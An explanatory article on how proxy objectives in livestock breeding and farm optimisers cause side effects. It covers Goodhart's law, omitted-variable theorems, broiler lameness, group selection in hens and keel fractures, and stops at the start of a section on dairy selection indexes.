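# Proxy objectives in automated livestock and crop management systems

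## How a farming goal becomes a number to optimise

Farms have used optimisers for decades. Breeding companies rank boars and bulls by a score, feed mills run software that finds the cheapest mix of ingredients for a ration, robots control when a cow can enter for milking, and controllers set the heat and light in greenhouses. Each of these systems is designed to raise or lower a number, such as daily weight gain, milk yield, feed cost or profit per square metre. Few people want the number for its own sake. Farmers want a living, shoppers want affordable food, and many people also want the animals to have decent lives and the streams below the fields to stay clean. The number stands in for those wishes because a program needs a measurable quantity, such as kilograms of milk, and "a good herd" is too vague to measure.

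Substituting a number for a farming goal often works well enough. In other cases, the number rose for years while things it left out got worse. Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, report that for at least three decades rising livestock productivity has come with negative side effects on health and fertility. Farmers have kept long records of their animals and yields, so farming is a good place to study what happens when people optimise a proxy.

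### From a wish to an objective

The owner of a farm that keeps sows and sells young pigs wants healthy sows, pigs that survive and grow, and an income. No single number captures all of this, so the industry counts pigs weaned per sow per year. Todd Thurman, a pig-production consultant writing in the trade outlet Swine Web, calls this count the standard way to judge a sow farm. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. When the owner or the company that breeds the sows tries to maximise it, the count becomes an *objective*, the quantity a system's builders want the system to maximise or minimise. The optimiser is whatever procedure searches for changes that raise the objective. It can be a program that ranks sows on their records, or a manager with a target to meet.

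Thurman argues that pigs per sow per year is a decent measure of a farm's efficiency but has gaps. A feeble pig counts as much as a strong one. The count also covers a single year, so a sow wearing out after a few litters does not lower the figure. Pig quality and sow longevity are *omitted variables*, things people care about that are not in the objective or its limits. A change in an omitted variable caused by pursuing the objective is a *side effect*. Thurman gives the example of litters too large for the sow to feed, which force the farm to buy expensive supplementary milk.

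The owner can bring longevity back in by adding it to the objective with a *weight*, a number that sets how much an extra year of a sow's life counts against an extra piglet. The optimiser will then still choose a shorter life if it yields enough extra piglets. The owner can instead set a *constraint*, a limit that the optimiser must stay within however many extra piglets it could gain by crossing it.

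Farms tend to use proxies that are easy to price. Managers of growing pigs track the feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed per kilogram of weight gained, and also care how fast the pigs grow. Both are about equally easy to measure, but anyone who knows the price of feed can put a value on better feed conversion, while the value of faster growth depends on barn space and the weights that meat packers will accept. Thurman, a consultant, thinks many farms overemphasise feed conversion for this reason. This view is based on experience and comes without data, but it is a plausible account of how part of a farming goal can be lost before any optimiser is involved.

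Animal welfare is even harder to turn into a number, because people disagree about what the goal is. Dawkins (2021), in *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, notes that welfare has no agreed definition and that researchers have proposed measures ranging from longevity to eye temperature. Machine learning may find the conditions that produce the best outcome, but someone must first define a good outcome.

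### Systems that control, advise or select

Farm optimisers act on the world in different ways, and the way they act affects how quickly anyone can notice and undo a mistake.

Some systems control equipment directly. Milking robots, automatic feeders, barn ventilation and greenhouse controllers act on sensor readings, often with nobody watching. Dawkins describes *precision livestock farming* (managing animals with sensors, automatic equipment and algorithms) as sensors plus control mechanisms that make decisions "either with or without human intervention". A change in settings, good or bad, reaches the animals within minutes or hours.

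Other systems advise the farmer. Ration software prints a recipe, a fertiliser model recommends a dose, and a lameness detector raises an alarm. A farmer who sees that the cows are leaving the new ration in the trough can ignore the recipe, so the farmer's judgement can account for variables the system omits. This protection depends on whether the farmer can see the side effect, and nitrate draining into groundwater isn't visible from the yard.

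A breeding programme's *breeding objective* is the list of traits it aims to improve and the relative emphasis on each. Geneticists rank candidate parents against this objective, commonly with a *selection index*, a weighted sum of estimated genetic values. Each round of selection changes the population only slightly, but the changes accumulate and can become large over many generations. Because they are genetic, farmers cannot switch them off. Pig litters have grown by about one piglet every five years since the 1990s, according to Douhard and colleagues, who also report no ceiling on growth, egg production or litter size in most selection experiments that ran for more than thirty generations.

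### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. A later, looser wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's law* in this sense describes a tendency but does not specify how the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

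**Noise (regressional).** Write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. Selecting the highest values of M favours both high G and lucky noise. Suppose a breeder selects sows on the size of one litter, and that true merit and luck are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across the herd. A sow that scores four piglets above average has an expected merit of only two above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics shows how far to discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both claims are right, because discounting corrects the forecast, but the top-scoring sow is still often not the best.

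Noise of this well-behaved kind makes selection disappointing but not harmful. Errors with a different distribution can make it harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. If very large discrepancies are not rare enough, the extreme scores reflect the discrepancy more than the goal, and further optimisation can be counter-productive.

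In **extremal** failure, optimisation pushes values outside their ordinary range, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have fitted a simple rule to ordinary data, where the terms they left out were too small to matter. Or the system may behave differently past some threshold, as a wind gauge does when it reads low above the speeds it was built for. Litter size looks like an example of the first. Counting piglets treats the sixteenth in a litter as equal to the tenth, but average birth weight falls as litters grow, and light piglets are more likely to die or do badly. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the records all come from the range in which the rule worked.

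In a causal failure, the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who sites windmills using a map of wind speeds and builds so many that they slow the wind. The map was accurate and the planner understood it, but the windmills made it unreliable. Feed conversion is arguably another example. A manager may reasonably read a good ratio as a sign of a thriving herd, but one dependable way to improve the ratio is to get pigs to eat less. Thurman writes that years of diets and breeding aimed at improving the ratio have produced pigs with weak appetites that grow slowly and cope badly with disease or heat.

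**Deliberate (adversarial) gaming** requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The pig-farm version is probably more common. Staff who earn a bonus for low mortality before weaning soon learn that they can record a weak newborn as stillborn. If the piglet then dies, its death isn't counted, and if it lives, it offsets another death in the records. Thurman asks new clients whether they pay such a bonus before looking at their records. This *metric gaming* improves the score without improving what it is meant to measure. It also distorts the farm's own diagnosis, because stillbirths and weak piglets call for different treatment.

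These mechanisms often occur together, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, counting piglets more accurately reduces the noise but doesn't weaken the incentive created by the bonus.

### Proxy failure without anyone cheating

The cobra story is about people cheating. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) that cheating is only one version of a more general process, which they call *proxy failure*. In their account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi in 1902, the regulator was the French colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents, and the proxy was rat tails handed in for a bounty. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents began to farm rats.

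An agent in this scheme can be anything that has more than one way of producing the proxy, even if it isn't a person or aware of anything. A dairy cow can give more milk by eating more or by drawing on her own body reserves, and a programme that selects on yield alone will favour either. John and colleagues hold that a pressure toward failure arises whenever feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Farm animals under selection meet both conditions.

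Pressure on a proxy does not always lead to failure, because a direct causal link between the proxy and the goal, or an outside force acting on the regulator, may keep the two aligned. For example, a breeding company that sold infertile sows would lose its customers, which limits how far litter size can drift from fertility. John and colleagues expect the worst results where regulators face few such checks.

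Nobody can simply drop proxies and pursue the goal itself. Regulators cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of a rule. They also have to choose between options, and to choose consistently they must be able to rank them, which in practice requires a single score. This is why a breeding index combines many traits into one number. A breeder with two hundred young boars and room for five needs to rank them.

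Researchers disagree about whether adding more measures helps. John and colleagues worry that adding new proxies can become a never-ending process. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, apply the account of proxy failure to their own field. Early welfare scientists wanted to look rigorous and chose markers of stress, such as hormone levels, because these were easy to measure objectively. The field then overlooked positive experiences for a long time. Browning and Veit think that a few well-chosen measures, each causally tied to a different part of welfare, could solve the problem. Their argument seems strongest where the parts of the goal are known, and weaker for side effects nobody has anticipated.

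Pernu (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, arguing that whether a proxy "fails" or "succeeds" depends on how wide a view the observer takes. Selecting farm animals for productivity has been an economic success and has made animal products cheaper for a growing population. Someone whose goal was cheap food could therefore call productivity a good proxy, but someone who also cared about the hen's welfare would not. Anyone who claims that a proxy has failed has to say which goal they mean, and on farms the people who pay for the optimiser are often not the people or animals that bear its side effects.

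Many of the documented farm cases involve no machine learning. They come from breeding statistics, linear programming (a method for finding the cheapest combination that meets a set of linear limits) and fixed control rules. The newer technology has a shorter record; in 2021 Dawkins described automated welfare assessment as still under development and, outside dairying, saw livestock farms lagging in many sectors. The older cases are still good evidence about objectives, because an objective is separate from the method used to maximise it. A neural network given the same objective as a linear program would omit the same variable, and a stronger optimiser would reach the extremes sooner. The older cases cannot show how errors arise from learning itself, as when a camera system trained on one breed misjudges the gait of another.

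### When the omitted things share a budget

Leaving a variable out of an objective does not always harm it, since the system may have no effect on that variable. Harm becomes likely when the variable draws on the same limited resource as the proxy, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which harm is certain.

The model describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives the optimiser an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. One feasibility limit covers all the attributes together, so once the limit binds, more of one means less of another. The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource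 to increase an attribute in the objective. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which reaching the minimum is a disaster, meaning that optimisation eventually drives total value below any chosen level, however low. This requires that changing the state of the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute satisfy the first requirement, given some technical conditions on how value and cost add up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four valued attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being) and an objective that includes only two. Total value rises, levels off and then drops,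 whichever two they choose.

For example, suppose an animal or a farm has 100 units of a resource to divide between two uses, with a units going to the first and b to the second. The true value is √a + √b, where the square roots represent diminishing returns. The proxy is √a, so b is an omitted variable.

| a | b | Proxy (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
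| 75 | 25 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving from (50, 50) to (100, 0) raises the proxy from 7.1 to 10 and lowers true value from 14.1 to 10. A farm that starts at (10, 90) sees the proxy and true value improve together until it reaches (50, 50), and could fairly conclude from its records that the proxy works. Beyond that point the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, slowly at first. Moving the last ten units raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers true value by about 2.6. True value stops falling at 10 only because b cannot go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall much further.

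The assumption that the proxy leaves something out is nearly always true on a farm. Two other assumptions are that more of each attribute is better and that the optimiser runs to the end, but real breeders and farmers often stop or change course. Animal scientists have scrutinised the assumption of a shared limit most. Their own version of it is *resource allocation theory*, which holds that an animal has a limited supply of energy, so whatever goes into milk, eggs or muscle is no longer available for repair, immunity and breeding.

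In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) conclude that past breeding goals focused on growth led to the neglect of fertility, welfare and health. Studies have often found negative *genetic correlations* between production and health or fertility, meaning that genes that favour one tend to work against the other. But Douhard and colleagues surveyed comparisons of high- and low-producing breeds and lines and found little support for a simple energy trade-off. Selecting animals to eat less per unit of product generally reduced the energy they used for maintenance, without the expected decline in survival or later reproduction. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* likewise cites cases in dairy cows and rabbits where selection for high production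 did not necessarily cause harm.

One reason is that the budget can grow, since a well-fed animal can eat more. If the total in the example rises from 100 to 150, the point (100, 50) becomes available, with a proxy of 10 and a true value of 17.1, both better than at the start. But an unrestricted optimiser would still put the whole budget into what the proxy measures, ending at (150, 0), where true value is 12.2, below the original 14.1. Time is also limited, and a better diet does not add any. High-yielding cows spend more of the day eating and less of it lying down. The theorem is best read as describing a real danger on farms, but whether a given trait is in danger depends on which limit it shares with the proxy, and that has to be measured case by case.

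Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the set-up can help. The first is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that a properly chosen proxy can rise only when true value rises too. With 150 units and b held at 50, the optimiser stops at (100, 50), and all of the proxy's gain is also a gain in true value. However, someone must know which attributes to hold fixed. The second change is to keep revising the objective so that it always contains the attributes in which one more unit of resource currently adds most value. At (10, 90), a unit spent on a adds about three times as much value as a unit spent on b, so √a is a good objective. At (50, 50), the two add the same amount, so the optimiser should stop or switch to another objective. This works only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people revising the objective.

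Breeders have added several of the damaged traits to their objectives, as dairy breeders did with fertility and health. In 2021, Douhard and colleagues looked across livestock species and could not tell whether these changes were large enough to halt the decline in those traits.

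## Breeding poultry for fast growth and high egg output

Chickens have changed faster under selection than any other major farm animal. The industry keeps *broilers*, which farms raise for meat and slaughter at about six weeks, and *layers*, which produce eggs for a year or more. A hen can have about 120 offspring in a year and a cock close to 1,000, according to the University of Alberta, while a cow may have one calf. Poultry breeders can therefore reject nearly every candidate and still have enough parents for the next generation.

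Breeders measure a trait, such as body weight at six weeks, in a large number of young birds. They rank the birds on that measurement, or on a genetic value estimated from the birds' own records and those of their relatives. They then mate the best few per cent, regardless of why those birds scored well, rear the chicks and repeat the process.

### How selection changes a trait nobody measures

Selecting on one trait can shift others. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for predicting the shift in an unselected trait y when a breeder selects on trait x:

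CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_g · σ_y

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of y per generation.
- i is the selection intensity, which is how far the chosen parents' average on x lies above the flock's average, in standard deviations.
- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic differences.
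- r_g is the genetic correlation between x and y.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of y among the birds.

Only r_g can be negative, so its sign determines whether y rises or falls. Suppose x is growth and y is walking ability. Let i = 2, roughly what a breeder gets by keeping the best 5% of birds, with h_x = 0.5, h_y = 0.3 and r_g = −0.2. Then walking ability falls by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations per generation. If these values stay constant, it falls by 1.2 standard deviations over twenty generations.

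A breeder would need to score more than two thousand birds in each of two successive generations to tell a drop of 0.06 standard deviations from chance. Over twenty generations, however, such drops add up to 1.2 standard deviations. If 5% of the original flock scored low enough to count as lame, about 33% would by then.

Ordinary farm records can also be misleading. Rauw and colleagues note that the correlation in these records combines genetic and environmental parts, which can have opposite signs. A chick that gets good feed and avoids infection will tend to grow and walk well. With the heritabilities above and an environmental correlation of +0.2, the observed correlation between growth and walking is about +0.14. The farmer would see faster-growing birds walking slightly better, even while selection for growth was slowly making the flock lame.

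The formula predicts the direction of a side effect more reliably than its size over decades. Estimates of r_g are imprecise and differ between populations, and selection itself changes r_g.

### What broiler breeders got

To measure the gain from breeding directly, researchers at the University of Alberta hatched 180 chicks from each of three strains: one unselected since 1957, another unselected since 1978, and a commercial Ross 308 broiler from 2005. All the birds ate the same modern diets in the same kind of pens for 56 days, so differences between the strains reflect their genes rather than better feed and housing.

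| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed per kg of weight gain, to 42 days | 2.88 kg | 1.90 kg | 1.67 kg |
| Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 kg | 17.0 kg | 9.4 kg |

The feed figures slightly overstate the gains from selection, because the 1957 birds spilled a lot of their feed. The growth figures are in line with other work. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which a 2001 broiler weighed 2.67 kg at 42 days, compared with 0.54 kg for a 1957 bird.

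The birds' shape changed as companies sold fewer of them whole. At a given body weight, the 1978 birds had no more of the main breast muscle than the 1957 birds, but the 2005 birds had far more. In 1962, American companies sold 83% of broilers whole. By 2005 they sold 11% whole and the rest as parts or processed products, which made breast meat worth selecting for.

This is a success by the breeders' own standard, and cheaper chicken benefited the people who bought it. The Alberta team weighed and dissected the birds but did not score how well they walked, so evidence of the harms has to come from other studies.

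### Legs, hearts and the limits of a body

Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 references on broilers, pigs and dairy cattle and found the most striking side effects in broilers. In one comparison, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain had died by 42 days, against 2.2% of birds from a 1957 strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, in which cartilage near the top of the shin bone fails to turn into bone, affected 47.5% of the 1991 birds and 1.2% of the 1957 birds. The two strains came from different populations, so growth may not explain all of the difference.

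Researchers selected one line of broilers for high weight at six weeks and another for low feed conversion. Among males, 28% of the weight line had severe dyschondroplasia, compared with 3% of the feed-conversion line. Mortality was 7.4% in the weight line and 2.0% in the feed-conversion line. Both measures are common commercial proxies for producing meat cheaply, and a breeder considering only finances might have chosen either.

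The review also describes weaker antibody responses in fast-growing birds, and turkeys so heavy that the males injured the females when mating. Turkey breeders switched to artificial insemination and carried on selecting for weight. The evidence was more mixed in pigs and cattle. Rauw and colleagues attributed the difference to broiler breeders' intense selection over short generations, almost entirely for body weight at a set age.

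Rauw and colleagues explain the side effects with a version of resource allocation theory. Survival, fertility and the other components of an animal's fitness multiply together, because an animal that scores zero on any of them leaves no offspring. The resources they use are added, so an animal with ten units might divide them evenly between two components, for a fitness of 5 × 5 = 25, or unevenly, for 8 × 2 = 16. Natural selection therefore favours intermediate values, but a breeder who rewards only one component pushes the animal towards the uneven split. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, leaving the animal with little in reserve for disease or heat.

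Douhard and colleagues later found little support for a simple energy version of this theory. Broilers illustrate why, since they do not obviously lack energy. Chicks from a heavy line ate close to what their guts could hold. In force-feeding experiments, researchers could get only 10% more feed into them than they ate by choice in their first three weeks, compared with 23% more for chicks from a light line.

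Oxygen supply is more likely to be the limit. Fast-growing muscle needs a lot of oxygen. Rauw and colleagues link a shortage to heart failure and to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen once known mainly from birds kept at high altitude. They cite work showing that selection for growth had reduced the heart's share of body weight. The Alberta team detected no difference between the 1957 and 2005 strains in heart size at a given body weight. These results are compatible because the heart grew more slowly than the rest of the body in all the Alberta strains, so a bird that is several times heavier at the same age has a proportionally smaller heart. That leaves less spare capacity, though *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions against concluding that rapid growth inevitably leads to heart failure.

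### How many broilers walk badly

The largest body of evidence on how well broilers walk comes from commercial farms. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues sent trained vets to 176 flocks belonging to five companies that together produced more than half of Britain's broilers. The vets scored about 51,000 birds from 0 (walks normally) to 5 (cannot stand), usually about three days before slaughter.

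At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds scored 3 or worse, and 3.3% scored 4 or 5, meaning they could hardly walk or could not stand. Experiments with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 can be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2022) cites research in which lame birds chose feed containing painkillers and others walked better after treatment. The true national figure was probably higher, because two large companies declined to take part and the sample had too few of the older birds that farms keep back after sending part of a flock to slaughter. In one company, 28% of birds scored 3 or worse on the first visit and 72% on visits to these leftover flocks.

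The survey is observational, so it cannot prove that growth causes lameness, but the pattern of risk factors is hard to explain otherwise. Birds walked better in flocks with longer nights, when chickens stop eating. They also walked better on diets containing whole wheat, which they digest slowly, and on broken, dusty feed pellets, which probably reduced how much they ate. These findings make sense if the birds' legs suffer when they grow as fast as they can.

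Breed and management both affected lameness. The survey covered two main commercial breeds, and a flock made up entirely of one scored 0.24 points lower (better) on average than a flock of the other. Farms would have had to cut stocking density by 18.5 kg of bird per square metre to get a similar gain. Results also varied widely between companies using broadly similar methods. One had 8.5% of birds scoring 3 or worse on first visits, while the other four had between 22.7% and 29.7%. So Britain's lameness rate in 2008 was not simply an unavoidable result of producing cheap chicken. Even so, Knowles and colleagues expected that most changes that would reduce lameness would also slow growth and reduce production.

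### Hungry parents

Broilers inherit their growth and appetite from their parents, and the parents have to live long enough to breed. The Alberta chicks hatched from flocks that were 46 weeks old, several times the age at which broilers are slaughtered.

Selection for weight seems to have weakened the birds' ability to feel full. When researchers damaged a brain region that controls appetite, hens from light lines became obese, as expected, but hens from heavy lines did not, which suggests that their appetite control was already largely missing. Rauw and colleagues report that when such birds get too heavy, their fertility falls and ovulation becomes irregular. In one pair of lines, 17.1% of the heavy hens' eggs had defects such as double yolks or missing shells, compared with 2.4% of the light hens' eggs.

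Farms therefore ration the feed of broiler breeding stock, often severely. This keeps the birds fertile and prevents diseases caused by excess weight, but it leaves them hungry for long periods, because their appetite was bred for unlimited feed and they get much less than they would choose to eat. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (2024) treats the welfare of breeding birds as one of eight areas in which growth rate matters. A breeder who records only the growth of the offspring will miss both the parents' hunger and the fertility problem that rationing solves.

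Rationing is one of several ways farmers have compensated for the side effects of selection. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, list others from the history of broilers: lighting schedules to deal with excessive appetite, extra males to replace those that died, antibiotics for birds more prone to disease, and changes to incubator temperatures when fewer eggs hatched. They describe selection as an optimisation in which some traits improve, others decline, and better management makes up for the declines. Such management makes the side effects harder to spot, because a flock's hatch rate can hold steady while its genetic ability to hatch declines.

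### Fast and slower-growing breeds

Trials that raise fast- and slower-growing breeds together are the most direct test of whether fast growth itself is the problem. The slower-growing birds mostly do better, with some exceptions.

In a 2022 trial, *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics*, slower-growing broilers walked better than fast-growing ones just before they reached 2.3 kg and had fewer sores on their feet and hocks. But they had more abnormalities in the growth plates of their leg bones, a difference that is hard to interpret because leg disorders were rare in both breeds. In *Providing a gradient from low to high light intensity* (2026), the slower-growing birds had worse hock burns than the fast-growing ones at 2.6 kg, though not at 2.1 kg. This might be because slower-growing birds take longer to reach a given weight and so spend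 more days on the litter. The age difference also means that comparing breeds at equal weight can give a different answer from comparing them at equal age.

Slower-growing breeds show a clearer advantage in survival in commercial data. *Broiler flocks in production systems with slower-growing breeds and reduced stocking density* (2024) reports lower mortality and fewer antibiotic treatments in the slower-growing flocks. These flocks also had more space, so the differences cannot be attributed to breed alone. Some experiments that kept housing the same also found lower mortality in slower-growing breeds, but others found no difference.

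A 2026 Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, is the main evidence on the other side. More than 10% of the birds that died or that farmers put down had leg disorders, and the rate did not differ significantly between production types. But dead birds are a poor sample for this question, because most birds that walk badly survive until slaughter. A breed could also have fewer deaths overall but the same proportion from leg disorders.

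Slower-growing chickens are more expensive to produce. *Effects of genetic strain, stocking density, and age on broiler behavior* (2024) notes that they yield less breast meat, convert feed less efficiently, and have only a small share of the American market. Some restaurant chains have since withdrawn from slower-growing breeds. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* (2018) estimates that a bird taking 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27% more feed energy than a current fast-growing one. The industry also has little left to gain from faster growth, according to the same model, since pushing growth to its apparent biological limit would save only 1.2 days and 8% of the feed energy.

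### Does giving leg health a weight fix the problem?

Breeding companies reply that much of this evidence describes older breeding practices. They now record leg health and include it in their selection indexes. This is a reasonable reply and the right kind of fix, but giving leg health a positive weight does not by itself stop it from declining.

In the earlier example, suppose the breeder ranks birds on growth plus w times walking ability, with both measured in standard deviations. Walking ability falls by 0.06 a generation at w = 0 and by about 0.04 at w = 0.1. It holds steady only when w reaches one third. At that weight the breeder gives up about an eighth of the progress in growth, which seems a modest loss. A company could truthfully say that its index includes leg health even if w were too small to stop the decline, and outsiders could not tell without seeing the weights or the results.

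The right weight for each trait in a selection index also changes over time. Misztal and Lourenco examine genomic selection, in which breeders use DNA markers to choose parents before the animals have their own records. In one broiler population with 150,000 genotyped birds, they estimate that the heritability of growth fell from 0.30 to 0.14. In pigs, they report that genomic selection has strengthened the unfavourable genetic correlations between growth and reproduction. An index built on old estimates can therefore give too little weight to the traits it was meant to protect. Misztal and Lourenco think selection can improve traits of low heritability up to a limit, if breeders record them in many animals.

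The published results are too patchy to settle the matter. Leg disorders were rare in the 2022 trial, and the Danish one found no difference between production types, as would be expected if selection for leg health had worked. But the 47.5% figure from 1991 is for a bone defect, the 27.6% from 2008 is for poor walking, and the Danish figure is for causes of death, so they don't form a trend. Gait scores don't always track leg abnormalities, so a company that selected against visible deformities could make real progress on them while many birds still walked badly. The 2026 Danish paper still takes its figure for poor walking from the 2008 survey. The companies' claim about what they select for is credible, but finding out whether the average broiler now walks better would take another survey on the scale of the one by Knowles and colleagues.

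### When the best hens make the worst flock

A laying hen's record depends partly on her neighbours, a problem that is harder to see in broiler weights. Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that lays well by bullying her cage mates looks like excellent breeding stock.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory. Each hen has a direct breeding value, A_D, for her genes' effect on her own performance, and a social breeding value, A_S, for their effect on each cage mate. In a cage of n hens, her total contribution is

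TBV = A_D + (n − 1) · A_S

In a cage of nine hens, an aggressive hen might have genes that add 20 eggs to her own output but reduce each of her eight neighbours' output by 4, for a total effect of 20 − 32 = −12. A placid hen whose genes add 5 eggs to her own output and 1 to each neighbour's has a total effect of +13. A breeder who ranks hens on their own egg counts will tend to pick the aggressive one, and if enough hens are like her, this selection reduces overall egg production. The same reversal has happened in the laboratory, where researchers selected individual flour beetles for larger population size and the next generation's population shrank.

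In an experiment that began in 1982, William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, selected hens by family rather than individually (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and he kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's performance. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. Eggs per hen housed, a count that includes the hens that died, rose from 91 to 237 a year.

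Most of that rise came from hens living longer. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third, from 52% to 68%. By the end, the death rate among selected hens kept in groups was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens kept alone. Muir inferred that farms might no longer need to trim such birds' beaks.

The size of the effect is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The unselected hens lived in single cages, so their mortality can't be used to estimate how much group mortality would have fallen anyway through changes in conditions. Muir's 1996 account also doesn't include a line selected on individual output. However, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL*, describe the hen work as a direct comparison from the same starting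 population, in which individual selection made survival worse.

Muir and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their own quail experiment. They selected two sets of birds for weight at 43 days using the same statistical method, with 16 to a cage, and recorded a bird that died as weighing zero. The only planned difference was that one set shared cages with relatives and the other with birds from other families. Over 17 overlapping rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 g per round in the family cages and by 0.13 g in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

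Their genetic estimates explain the tenfold gap. The variance of the birds' direct effects on their own weight was 24.6. Adding their effects on 15 cage mates, using the formula from Ellen and colleagues, brings the total heritable variance to about 223. Most of the potential for improvement through selection therefore lay in how the birds affected one another. Selection on individual records favours birds that grow by any means, including taking their neighbours' feed. When the neighbours are relatives, the harm a bird does lowers its own family's records and counts against it.

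Commercial breeders can't simply copy Muir's method. Choosing whole families speeds up inbreeding, although Muir and colleagues calculate that putting about 20% of the weight on group performance would capture most of the benefit. Ellen and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether social effects matter in broilers, because farms keep them in one large flock with no separate groups to compare. They also say layer breeders already have part of the solution. Breeders commonly judge a rooster by daughters that share cages, and those records include the daughters' effects on one another even if nobody models them. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* describes a programme that records egg output in individual cages, and mortality and feather condition in group cages.

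### Broken breastbones

Records of a group's egg output reflect the harm hens do to each other only because hens that die stop laying. A hen with a broken bone often keeps laying, so her injury may not show up in these records.

The keel, the ridge along the breastbone that anchors the flight muscles, is the bone that causes the most concern. Keel fractures are common in commercial laying hens, and high output is plausibly part of the cause. Annual egg production per hen doubled in less than half a century. Each shell takes roughly two grams of calcium, and the hen draws some of it from her skeleton when her gut can't supply it fast enough. Shell and bone therefore compete for limited calcium. When resources are limited in this way, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts harm to whatever the objective omits.

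Egg output can't be the only cause of keel damage, because housing also has a large effect. Hens in conventional cages have less keel damage than hens in systems where they can move about, jump and fly. Heavy laying may weaken the bone, while falls and collisions determine how often it breaks. If so, moving high-output hens out of cages gives them more freedom but also causes more fractures, unless breeders also select for stronger bones.

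Selecting against keel fractures is harder than selecting for egg number, because eggs can be counted every day at little cost, while finding a fracture in a live hen takes an X-ray or a trained person feeling the bone. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe the same bias towards easily recorded traits across livestock breeding. *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* (2026) gives the breeding goal of one line from Novogen, a French breeding company, and calls it similar to those of most commercial layers. The goal includes egg number, egg quality, body weight, survival and behaviour, but the description mentions no bone trait. The company keeps its selected hens laying until they are 90 weeks old.

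## Breeding dairy cows for milk yield, and the later repair of the index

American dairy breeding is more open than poultry breeding, where outsiders rarely see the weights that companies put on each trait. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published national selection indexes since 1971, including the value of each trait, and farms contribute records on millions of cows. Researchers can use these records to track fertility from the decades when the index left it out to the decades after geneticists added it.

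A dairy cow has to calve to start giving milk, so farmers want her pregnant again within a few months of each calving. They often cull cows that fail to conceive.

### How a selection index works

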